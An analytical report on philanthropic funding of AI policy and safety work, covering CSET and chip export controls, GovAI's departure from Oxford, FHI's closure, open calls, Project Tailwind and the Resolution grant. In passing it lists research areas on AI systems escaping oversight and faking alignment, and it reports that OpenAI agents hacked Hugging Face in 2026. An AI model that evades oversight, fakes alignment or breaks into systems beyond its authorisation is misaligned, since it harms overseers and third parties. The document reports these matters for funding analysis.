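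Many of CSET's founders had come from government, so it is hard to know how much CSET contributed to these moves. Matheny had already been a senior intelligence official and might well have received a White House post without CSET. CSET is more likely to have made a difference for Buchanan, an academic who worked under Matheny there and then followed him into government, though he was already an established writer on cybersecurity before he joined CSET.

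Open Philanthropy's worry about premature advice was partly justified. Working early helped CSET with some subjects, such as disinformation written by language models, on which its researchers published a study in May 2021, 18 months before the release of ChatGPT. But in its 2023 report CSET took credit for noticing that growth in the computing power used for AI was slowing. That judgement now looks wrong. In 2025 Toner described a reported plan to send hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's next chips to the United Arab Emirates as "an unbelievable amount of computing power".

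There is little sign that CSET led to early regulation of AI companies in the United States. In 2024 its governance researchers showed how agencies could address AI safety using powers they already had. Open Philanthropy also became less worried about early regulation, and by 2025 its leaders supported some new safety laws. The most forceful government action connected with CSET's work was aimed abroad.

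### From AI chips to export controls

CSET began in 2019 by asking what progress in AI depends on. It looked at talent, data and computing power, and studying computing power led it to chips. Toner explained the reasoning to 80,000 Hours in 2025. An export ban works only if the buyer cannot get the product elsewhere, so a country that stopped selling light bulbs to a rival would mostly hurt its own manufacturers. But a single Dutch company builds the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to make advanced chips, and mostly American firms supply the software for designing chips. If China cannot buy them, it will struggle to build its own chip industry and will keep depending on American chips.

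The Biden administration announced its new export controls on 7 October 2022. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, called them "a genuine landmark". The controls stopped the American designers Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. They also covered chipmaking machines and supercomputers. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official responsible, discussed both three weeks later in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

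CSET's claim is strongest on the machines. Its researchers studied that supply chain before the government imposed controls on the kinds of equipment they had identified. In 2023 CSET wrote that its work had "helped inform thinking across multiple administrations" on the subject. But it named no official or document, so the evidence is much weaker than in the Nunn–Lugar case, where Senator Nunn himself described the effect of Carter's study.

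CSET claimed less on the chips themselves. By its own account, it "pivoted" after the October announcement to the related problem that Chinese firms might rent the forbidden chips through cloud services. The ban on chips is also hard to square with the case for controlling chipmaking machines. Toner argued that China would remain a customer for American chips, but refusing to sell it the best ones gives it a strong reason to make its own.

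The think tank is linked to the chip ban more closely through people than through research. The news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports, according to the Washington Examiner. Matheny had also held a senior post in technology and security, but he left the White House in June 2022, four months before the ban was announced. Other people have at least as good a claim to having shaped the policy. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, called the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, an architect of it. Buchanan said that while in government he answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

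Some of the remaining evidence links CSET to the October rules only by timing. According to CSET's news pages, a 2022 CSET report found that China's military relied on American technology for its AI chips, and Weinstein proposed a new system of export controls to a congressional commission that same year. But the United States had already acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei by 2018, before CSET existed, and Toner says Chinese leaders had expected such treatment since at least 2015.

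The evidence suggests that CSET's research helped officials choose which machines to control, and that at least one of its former staff helped design the limits on chips. But Washington might have restricted the trade even if CSET had never opened.

It is also uncertain whether the controls have made anyone safer. Toner thinks the limits on machines gave the United States an advantage without provoking China much, but she is less sure about the limits on chips. She regrets that the argument over chips drew attention away from the limits on machines, which she thinks officials have enforced poorly. She also says the policy's purpose kept changing. Officials first talked about weapons and human rights, then about stopping China from building very advanced AI, and later about selling more chips than China does.

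The controls are an example of Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty. They might slow China's AI and leave more time for safety work, or they might contribute to the kind of race that Open Philanthropy had warned about in 2019. If they contribute to a race, then the more influence CSET had, the more harm its funding contributed to.

### New leaders and new donors

CSET appointed Toner interim executive director from 2 September 2025, replacing Murdick (CSET 2025). CSET still called her interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, but her profile on Georgetown University's site, *Helen Toner*, now lists her as executive director. In October 2025 CSET also formed a six-member advisory board that included Estevez, who had been in charge of the chip controls at the Commerce Department.

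Outside Washington, people know Toner best as one of the four OpenAI board members who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. She told 80,000 Hours that she was the only member of that board with strong professional roots away from the West Coast, so Silicon Valley could not destroy her reputation. The Georgetown grant had given an expert on AI companies a professional base that did not depend on their goodwill, though no one had listed this among the grant's goals.

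She took over as the founding money was due to run out. Murdick had expected the 2021 grants to last through 2025, and had promised in 2023 to find a wider range of donors. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 13 donors who gave that year, and Open Philanthropy is not among them. Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, the NobleReach Foundation, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple, Nvidia and the defence contractor Leidos gave smaller sums, as did Richard Danzig, whose report had helped to inspire the centre. CSET also invites companies and foundations to pay to join a supporters' group called the CSET Forum.

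The list does not show whether these donors have replaced Open Philanthropy. If each gave the minimum for its band, the total was about $2.4 million. To reach the old average of $15 million a year, Falls and Google.org would have had to give more than $10 million between them, even if everyone else gave the maximum. That is possible, since both appear in the $1 million to $10 million band of CSET's *Funding Policy*, which covers gifts from all years. But it would be much more than most donors had given before. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, gave $275,000 for 12 months in October 2024. CSET may also have had money left from earlier grants.

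Some of the new income comes from companies that CSET studies. Nvidia has lobbied hard over export controls, though its gift of less than $15,000 is unlikely to have bought much influence. Google.org gave more than 60 times as much. CSET's policy is to accept money only from donors who respect its independence and to require staff to disclose outside interests, with reviews twice a year. Those rules address researchers' own conflicts of interest better than the temptation to avoid topics that would upset a major donor. Open Philanthropy's money created that temptation too, although its founders were not in the chip business.

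### The original gap in 2026

CSET still gives officials technically informed advice on AI and security, and in that sense it does what Open Philanthropy paid for. It is unclear whether CSET has made those officials less fixated on superiority.

In 2019 Toner argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that talk of an AI arms race was premature. In April 2025 CSET held a symposium called *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, where Estevez was the main speaker. One of CSET's most prominent studies that year analyzed nearly 3,000 Chinese military contracts for AI, and CSET organized a conference around it with the chairman of the House committee on China. The work is careful, and Toner says it aims to describe reality without advocating a position, but its natural use is to help the United States stay ahead of China.

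In 2023 one of the centre's five lines of research, called Assessment, covered accidents, failures and ways of testing AI systems. The 2025 report describes seven teams, none of which has accidents as its main subject, though the governance team publishes on how AI causes harm. Toner told ChinaTalk that most of her colleagues are not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will soon match people at nearly everything.

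Toner has begun to move CSET back towards the original concerns of its funder, Open Philanthropy, which are close to her own. In July 2025 CSET held a private workshop on AI systems that do AI research, which some people expect to cause sudden and dangerous progress. Toner found it surprisingly hard to get experts who disagreed about the outcome to make different predictions about what would happen first. Those who expected progress to hit limits could treat fast progress as reaching the limits sooner, and those who expected an explosion could treat each setback as temporary. This is the sort of question Open Philanthropy wanted someone in Washington to work on. Toner's letter for the 2025 report lists four priorities for the coming year: security and governance at the frontier of AI, the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI by US national security agencies, and a system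 for mapping scientific research.

One argument for this balance is that officials who trust CSET on Chinese procurement may listen when it warns about accidents, while a centre that talked only about accidents might never get a meeting with them. Toner says she enjoys translating between the people in California who worry about AI catastrophe and the more staid national security world in Washington. The argument would be stronger with an example of an official who came for the research on China and left more worried about accidents, but CSET's annual reports, which mention many briefings, don't include one.

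### How far one success can be generalised

CSET shows that a funder can create a large, respected policy institute inside a university in less than three years, and that such an institute can outlast its founder. This was uncertain before 2019. Toner recalls that when people heard the idea of a whole organisation for technology and national security, they asked whether she meant four people.

CSET's success is a poor guide to how often the same approach would work. A funder might think it equally likely that such institutes succeed one time in five or four times in five. If it picks one to follow before anyone knows the outcome, and that one succeeds, it should raise the chance it gives the higher rate from 50% to 80%. But if somebody picks the institute afterwards because it did well, and at least one was bound to do well at either rate, the chance should stay at 50%. CSET is somewhere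 between these two cases. It was so expensive that people would have noticed if it had failed, but it also gets more attention than it would have if it had closed in 2022.

It is also impossible to tell from one case how much each of CSET's advantages mattered. It had an unusually well-connected director, a famous university, several years of secure money, and a subject that was about to become urgent in Washington because of the rivalry with China. A different director with the same money might have done nearly as well, and so might Matheny with a third of it.

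The field is also far more crowded than it was in 2019. Toner told ChinaTalk that one of CSET's founding aims was to inspire imitators. She said that RAND, a much larger think tank, now has a big programme on technology and security, and that CSIS does more translation and data work. RAND is a doubtful example of imitation, because Matheny now runs it. A funder that made the same grant today would probably have less effect, because officials who want advice on AI can already get it from several places.

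## Case history: a research group leaves Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left the University of Oxford in 2021 because its director, Allan Dafoe, had been offered a senior job at the AI company DeepMind, and the university would not let him hold both posts. No funder decided that GovAI should become independent. Its host, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), stayed at Oxford and closed in April 2024. The two groups had belonged to the same faculty and had the same largest funder, so comparing them gives some idea of how a university helps and hinders a group like GovAI.

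### From Yale to Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including how it might end. The IT entrepreneur James Martin provided enough money for three years. GovAI grew out of a group at Yale that began studying the global politics of AI in 2016. Dafoe set up the Governance of AI Program at FHI the following year. By GovAI's own account, the centre dates from 2018, when Dafoe also published a research agenda. Anders Sandberg, who spent 18 years at FHI, wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the programme and the agenda had given the field "a name, a plan, and a home".

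FHI had spent part of its first decade on work its staff thought less important, because they could get money for it. A reinsurance company supplied a fifth of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, and FHI researchers studied risk in the insurance business. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had ever received. The money came with few restrictions, and FHI used it to let staff start their own teams, of which Dafoe's became the largest. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

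The faculty had too few administrators to handle new appointments as FHI grew, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. As a result, FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 for GovAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups. GovAI planned to use the grant to bring in two senior researchers and a postdoc as visitors.

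### The offer from DeepMind

GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that the group left because the university told it that Dafoe could not hold a dual appointment, and GovAI could not remain an Oxford research centre without one. Its staff had already considered setting up a non-profit, partly because they expected much less administration. Being based at Oxford also mattered less than it once had, because most people in GovAI's network worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

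Sandberg gave a different reason, writing that GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the faculty's administration. Each account is probably biased. GovAI had reason to be polite in 2021, since several of its staff still worked at FHI and needed the university's approval to help with the new organisation. Sandberg was writing just after Oxford had closed his institute. The accounts are compatible, though, because the freeze would have made leaving more attractive whatever Dafoe did.

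But GovAI might well have stayed without the DeepMind offer. In later years, when their position was much worse, FHI's senior staff also talked about leaving Oxford but never did. The offer forced GovAI to decide while it still had a full team.

Funders made the departure practical. GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 to pay for its work over the following years. The donors were Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and an anonymous non-profit. Without that money, the researchers would probably have scattered to other universities and companies.

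The new organisation was not yet a legal entity. The Centre for Effective Altruism, whose parent charity later took the name Effective Ventures, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving donations and handling administration on GovAI's behalf. GovAI called the arrangement temporary when it relaunched, but the sponsorship lasted until 2024. Some online directories give 2023 as the year GovAI became independent, but it left neither Oxford nor its sponsor that year.

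### Who paid for GovAI

Grants from GovAI's two best-documented funders look like this:

| Year | Open Philanthropy | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $450,000 | None listed |
| 2021 | About $2.5 million | $861,000 |
| 2022 | $51,000 | None listed |
| 2023 | $3 million | $121,000 |
| 2024 | $3.5 million | None listed |
| 2025 | At least $5.8 million | $756,000 |

The 2021 figure for Open Philanthropy is an estimate. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* puts the funder's total at nearly $3 million by July 2022, and subtracting the 2020 grant leaves about $2.5 million. The same page gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total as "over $600,000", which is less than the sum of the grants listed in Longterm Wiki's online database entry *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*.

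Several of the other entries are easy to miscount. In March 2024 Open Philanthropy recorded its May 2023 grant as $1.5 million, but by July 2024 Good Ventures listed the same grant as $3 million. The total for 2024 combines Open Philanthropy's $2.5 million in October with two grants in November, one of $400,000 over two years and one of $600,000 over three years. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* reproduces a note from the funder that the two November grants were separate.

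The 2025 figure is the sum of about $3 million from February and the $2.8 million in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*. It excludes a May 2025 grant of unknown size. The table also excludes a $441,613 field-building grant. Longterm Wiki dates that grant to February 2025, but the funder's description suggests it was GovAI's next grant after December 2021.

Open Philanthropy's grants, nearly all for general support, therefore come to at least $15 million over six years, about a seventh of what it gave CSET. In 2024 GovAI expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its costs for two years, with room to grow, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). Other donors have included the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation, Longview Philanthropy and Frank Batten IV.

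### What independence changed

GovAI relaunched with a core team of ten, including Dafoe, who had become its president and was working at DeepMind. Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, ran it as acting director and later as director. GovAI has grown quickly since then.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at end of year | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |

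The staff figures include researchers on one-year visits, so the permanent team is smaller. GovAI now has about as many people as FHI had at its peak.

Sandberg recalled that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose main subject was not philosophy. Because the university made it so hard to dismiss anyone, FHI also hired on contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. GovAI could make its own hiring decisions. Lennart Heim arrived there on a three-month fellowship with little experience, became a visiting scholar and then joined the staff. Within two years he was a leading expert on governing AI through access to computing power.

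FHI also had to pay its recruits on Oxford's pay scales, according to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history by the journalist Ough based on interviews with former staff. GovAI can set its own pay scales. It is hard to tell how much this affected salaries, because GovAI's published staff costs, about $7 million in 2025, include payments to short-term fellows.

FHI staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. They jokingly named this amount of work "the Oxford". In 2020 an FHI researcher was offered money to extend a COVID-19 forecasting project to the whole world, but the extension never happened because it was too difficult for the university to accept the grant and hire outside software engineers. GovAI, by contrast, increased its fellowship from 12 places in 2022 to 81 in 2025.

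GovAI said in 2021 that independence would let it do more to build the field and advise governments. It has since lent staff to Britain's science and technology department and to the OECD. Its head of policy, Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI. In November 2024, GovAI and the British government's AI Security Institute held a conference for about 100 people on how companies should manage the risks of their most advanced systems.

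Leaving Oxford probably made this easier, but it was not essential. FHI also lent researchers to government, and its staff advised the United Nations. GovAI did some of its most influential work at Oxford, including the 2018 agenda and a 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues on how AI systems could learn to cooperate. That paper led to a new $15 million foundation.

GovAI started with an advisory board of five that included Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. The board took on legal responsibility for the organisation in 2024, and both left it. Dafoe's departure ended an awkward arrangement in which a DeepMind employee helped oversee research on regulating AI companies. Four of the five current directors work at universities.

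**Location.** After leaving the university, GovAI stayed in the city of Oxford, in the same building as FHI. In April 2025 it moved to King's Cross in central London. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) explains that the group wanted to recruit from a larger pool and be closer to policymakers. The government minister for AI spoke at an event in the new office in November 2025.

Independence has clearly saved GovAI's researchers time, but it may not have saved money. In 2021 GovAI had hoped for lower overheads, but by 2023 they were $1.1 million, or 28% of its spending. Its operations team more than doubled in 2024 as it took over the work GovAI's sponsor had been doing, and GovAI has since hired recruiters, an office manager and a lawyer. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts spending on facilities and equipment at about 20% of the total, or $2.4 million, compared with about $600,000 the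 year before. Part of the increase was the one-off cost of fitting out the London office.

### Where senior people went

Several of the people who built GovAI have left. Dafoe went on to lead DeepMind's team for long-term AI strategy and governance. Anne le Roux, who helped set up the independent organisation, joined Anthropic in 2023 as chief of staff to its president. Emma Bluemke, who had turned the fellowship from an informal group of four into a large programme, also went to Anthropic. Heim left to lead a team at RAND.

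Jade Leung, who was in the Oxford programme when it began in 2017, became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By late 2025 she was also the British prime minister's adviser on AI.

A funder trying to build a field can also gain from moves like these. Leung and Heim took their expertise to organisations that advise or belong to governments, which is what Open Philanthropy had hoped for. The moves to AI companies are harder to judge, because they may make those companies more careful but also leave fewer outside experts to scrutinise them.

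GovAI has kept growing despite these departures. Six more people were due to join in January 2026. GovAI planned to expand its research team by 25–50% during the year, host about 100 fellows and open an office in Washington. It had wanted a presence there since at least 2024, but that year it spent less time on American policy than on British or European policy.

### Why Oxford closed FHI

FHI shrank while GovAI grew. By June 2022, FHI had no more staff than in 2017. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

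The Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. The university said publicly only that it regularly reviewed how best to organise research. Bostrom told Ough that the university's private explanation was that it did not have the administrative capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

Former staff told Ough that they thought the faculty was trying to stifle their work, and that relations worsened when a new chair took over in 2018. The chair declined to comment, so there is little evidence from the faculty's side. But some of FHI's own people also criticised it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once ran its administration and now sits on GovAI's board, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg admitted that FHI had put too little effort into university politics. Owen Cotton-Barratt,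 who led its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised his management. He thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom believed it set FHI back by about a year.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. He says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had played no part in FHI's closure. Even so, FHI spent seven months without its director when it badly needed someone to negotiate for it.

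Open Philanthropy had made the largest gift in the faculty's history, but it had no power over the faculty's hiring and could do little to help. At FHI's request, it asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but FHI staff told Ough that this was poorly received.

### University hosting and independence

GovAI left Oxford and grew to 40 people, while FHI stayed and closed. The groups also differed in subject and management, so their histories don't show that research groups should leave universities. GovAI worked on a subject that governments suddenly cared about after 2022, whereas FHI studied topics ranging from pandemics to extraterrestrial life. GovAI had new managers, while FHI's director disliked managing. GovAI might have grown quickly inside a more helpful university, and an independent FHI might have struggled under the same leadership.

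The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, supports this more cautious reading. Like FHI, it studied how to do the most good in the long run, and it was still open when Ough wrote. He described it as "more academically legible" than FHI, meaning that its work was closer to what philosophers expect of each other. The faculty valued articles in leading journals, while FHI cared more about ideas that might change the world. Georgetown, by contrast, let CSET hire quickly, so universities do not always prevent this kind of growth.

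Universities were also most useful to these groups when the groups were small. In 2005 hardly anyone would have taken an independent institute for the future of humanity seriously, and Martin's money came through a large gift to Oxford. FHI's Oxford affiliation was valuable enough that its staff were reluctant to give it up even when the institute was failing. GovAI could leave Oxford after four years because by then it had a research agenda, a network and funders who knew its work.

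The £13.3 million grant is the clearest warning to funders that general support loses much of its value if someone else decides whether the group may hire. Before making a grant, a funder can ask the university who will approve appointments, how long approval takes and who can block it. Open Philanthropy might have learned more from those answers than from FHI's research plans.

As an independent organization, GovAI no longer needs a faculty's permission to hire, but it has to raise about $1 million a month. It has said since 2024 that it wants to rely less on a small number of donors. Open Philanthropy's known grants for 2025 equaled about half of GovAI's spending that year.

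## Open calls and large grants for new organisations

Open Philanthropy could judge the leader and team at both CSET and GovAI before funding them. In an open call, the funder knows what work it wants done but not who should do it, so it publishes a description of that work.

An open call steers applicants towards a particular problem, while a funder that waits for applications receives proposals for whatever the applicants already wanted to do. A call also reaches people the funder does not know, which a grant to one trusted leader does not. But the funder's staff have to understand the problem well enough to describe it, and then read every application. Such calls were the exception for Open Philanthropy, which, Manifund notes, usually finds its grants through its own research.

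### The $40 million call of 2025

Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said a few months before the call that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this work for a year or two. But when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

An open call could show whether such projects were rare or just hard for the funder to find. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Researchers had until 15 April 2025 to send a 300-word expression of interest. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. They could pay for computing, salaries, a new university laboratory or a new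 research organisation, though new organisations would have to meet a higher standard.

The call listed 21 research areas in five groups and marked eight of them as favourites.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | Testing whether AI systems could work together to escape human oversight |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | Studying when a model pretends to share its trainers' goals |
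| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | Estimating the chance of behaviour too rare to appear in tests |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | Finding new ways to align AI far more capable than people |

The staff warned that the list reflected what their evaluators knew about and was not an objective ranking. They also said they would be hard to convince on three topics, including new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Yet a main reason they gave for the call was their doubt that existing techniques would work on such systems. A published list therefore works best for gaps that the funder's staff already understand. Someone with a more unusual idea could still apply, but had less reason to do so.

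Open Philanthropy's page for the call does not list the winners, though some recipients have announced their awards. Granted AI, a grants listing site, reproduces a university notice from September 2025 that the computer scientist Huan Sun had won two awards. The funder's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, but the $40 million planned for the call would account for less than a quarter of that increase.

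The British government's AI Security Institute has published more about a similar call, the Alignment Project. It received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and announced a first group of 60 grantees. The project has £27 million for research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. As with Elon Musk's programme ten years earlier, far more people wanted to do the work than the funder could fund. These figures don't show how many of the rejected proposals were good, which Favaloro had wondered about.

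Other funders use the same method on a smaller scale. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a joint call with Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million for work on how countries such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands can make AI safer. The United States and China will almost certainly build the most advanced systems first, but other countries contribute to the chip industry and could test AI systems independently or check whether the great powers are keeping an agreement. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million.

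The money comes from elsewhere, but some of the people involved are familiar. GovAI's Markus Anderljung is one of the six advisers, and Julian Hazell, who used to work on Open Philanthropy's governance team, helped to draft the call. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, and the foundation expected to make its final decisions within eight weeks, or by 18 December for the last applicants. Nobody will be able to judge the work for at least several months.

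### Money at Matheny's discretion

In July 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to RAND, a think tank it had already supported, and let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend it. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny put the money into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

The funder had backed Matheny before, with the $55 million that launched CSET. This gift was about a ninth as large. It also carried less risk, because RAND already had researchers, administrators and a reputation in Washington. Matheny could move the money to a new problem without writing a proposal.

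It is harder to tell what such a gift pays for. If Matheny would have found $6 million for the centre elsewhere in RAND's budget, the gift paid for whatever he would otherwise have cut. A grant for a specified project can have the same problem, but the funder can at least check on the project.

Some evidence suggests that RAND's researchers do not simply produce findings that suit their funder. Berger and Oehlsen point to a RAND paper which found that the language models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Another group funded by Open Philanthropy found that models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens. The two papers studied somewhat different conditions, so they could both be right.

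### Project Tailwind

By May 2026 Coefficient Giving, as the funder was by then called, was relying less on applications. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for job applicants, a member of its staff explained that many critical gaps had attracted no good proposals. The staff had closed one open call to make time for a more active method, in which they identify a gap, recruit someone to start an organisation that would fill it, and help that person get going. They thought the field needed dozens of new projects, including:

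- a credible scorecard that rates AI companies
- better ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works
- technology for verifying that countries or companies are keeping agreements about AI
- more specialised outside auditors

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, opened this search to the public. *Build something important*, which introduces the list of initiatives, says that a grantmaker has endorsed each idea and wants to fund a solution. Coefficient Giving advertises these as problems "that no one owns", though the introduction says that people may already be working on some of them. Existing teams can apply, and founders can propose their own ideas.

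A founder can ask for money at three stages.

| Stage | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months | Develop and test an idea, and build a team |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months | Launch an organisation and expand it |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not specified | Start a very large organisation, or expand a proven one |

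The first stage doesn't require a legal entity, and a founder whose idea is going well can apply for the next stage after as little as three months. Coefficient Giving encourages founders to pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. It prefers non-profits but will consider public-benefit corporations, which are companies legally committed to a social purpose. Its software filters out submissions that appear to be AI-written or have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI, and its staff do not expect to answer all the others. They invite promising candidates to send a proposal, and the strongest candidates may go straight to a short pitch meeting.

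Besides the public call, Coefficient Giving is recruiting talent scouts and paying a bounty to people who refer successful founders, which suggests it doubts that all the right people will come forward unprompted.

Tailwind is too new to have results. A pre-seed grant lasts at least nine months, so even a founder who received one on the first day would be funded until at least June 2027. Results may be hard to measure even then. Tailwind's staff warn founders that a non-profit has no growing revenue to show that it is succeeding, and that the catastrophes it has prevented are nearly impossible to measure.

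Earlier efforts to start organisations give a little evidence. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot incubator in London in the winter of 2024–25 with eleven young organisations, several of which soon received initial funding. This funding is only weak evidence of what the organisations went on to achieve.

Redwood Research, a technical safety group that Open Philanthropy helped to start, has more results to show. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the incident. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, discussed the case in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) and said that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in saying so, but he may well be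 right, because few customers pay for independent research of this kind. However, he could pick Redwood as an example after it had succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how the next organisation will do.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The grant, the funder's largest for AI safety so far, did not come from a public call.

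According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the organisation, previously called Sequent, receives a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. The base alone is slightly more than Open Philanthropy gave CSET in four grants. It includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on to other researchers and to shared services the field depends on. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder.

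Irving's team wants to use AI systems to speed up research on the theory of alignment, alongside small and medium-sized experiments. They argue that the best models can now make real progress on theory, and that theoretical results can be checked more reliably than work that aims to raise a score. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, for example, but a higher score on a safety test doesn't necessarily mean a model is safer. The funder's preferences in 2025 were very different, with only two of its 21 areas listed under "trust from first principles".

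The conditions protect about a third of the money if Resolution cannot find enough good people. But they depend on how large the organisation becomes, which the funder can observe quickly, rather than on whether the research succeeds. Success is also hard to define in advance, because Resolution would consider it useful to find obstacles that show why alignment is difficult.

The grant's effect will depend heavily on where the staff come from. If the base grant pays for 80 researchers, 60 of whom would otherwise have done safety research elsewhere, it adds 20 people to the field at a cost of $5.4 million each. Resolution argues that all its researchers will achieve more together, with plenty of computing power, than they would apart. It plans to pay well above the norm for non-profits and universities, so it may draw people away from them as well as from AI companies.

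Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. In 2025, its staff had allowed about two months to decide on applications for as little as $50,000. Coefficient Giving took only 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to approve $10 million for him to set up an institute. He plans to encourage other leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

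Moving quickly makes sense if transformative AI may be a few years away, because an organisation needs time to hire people before it can do useful work. But it also gives the funder less chance to discover problems like the hiring freeze at Oxford. By December 2026 it was still too early to tell whether Resolution's research would make advanced AI safer, or whether six weeks had been long enough to choose well.

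### Founders, money or grantmakers' time

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff called top talent the field's bottleneck on Tailwind's pages, and in the post that launched the project, Coefficient Giving said its own staff's time was the main thing that prevented it from doing more. These can both be true, because the funder might have too few people to assess existing projects while the field has too few people to start new ones.

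The argument for valuing grantmakers' time rests on how much money each of them directs. According to the May appeal, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and might direct over $100 million. At those rates, it takes between 10 and 33 people to commit $1 billion, roughly what the funder expected to give to AI work in 2026. If the funder hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually goes unspent for another year.

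The blogger Scott Alexander was unconvinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, including the evaluation group METR and the research training programme MATS. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, to give away millions of dollars over a month or two. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

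Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. The organisation may want more varied donors, the next dollar may do less good there than elsewhere, or it may have grown since its last grant and be waiting for staff to review it again. Only the last reason is a shortage of grantmakers. Alexander's argument is therefore persuasive for renewals, where a funder willing to accept rougher judgements could move money faster. It is less persuasive for new organisations, because looking for a founder takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application.

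Alexander also asked why the funder could not hire some of the many bright young people who want such jobs. Hazell had told him earlier that grantmakers needed about six years of experience. The reply gave four counterexamples, all people who had joined the governance team during or soon after their studies, though another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The funder also had too few experienced managers to supervise new recruits. So the shortage comes partly from the funder's own standards and structure, which it can change more easily than the supply of founders.

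Small projects still have trouble getting funding. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which introduces a public database of funding opportunities, argues that large funders are best suited to making large grants and to funding people they already know. A project that needs $30,000 to keep running for another three months may be too small for them. Tailwind's minimum is nearly five times the average grant from the former Long-Term Future Fund.

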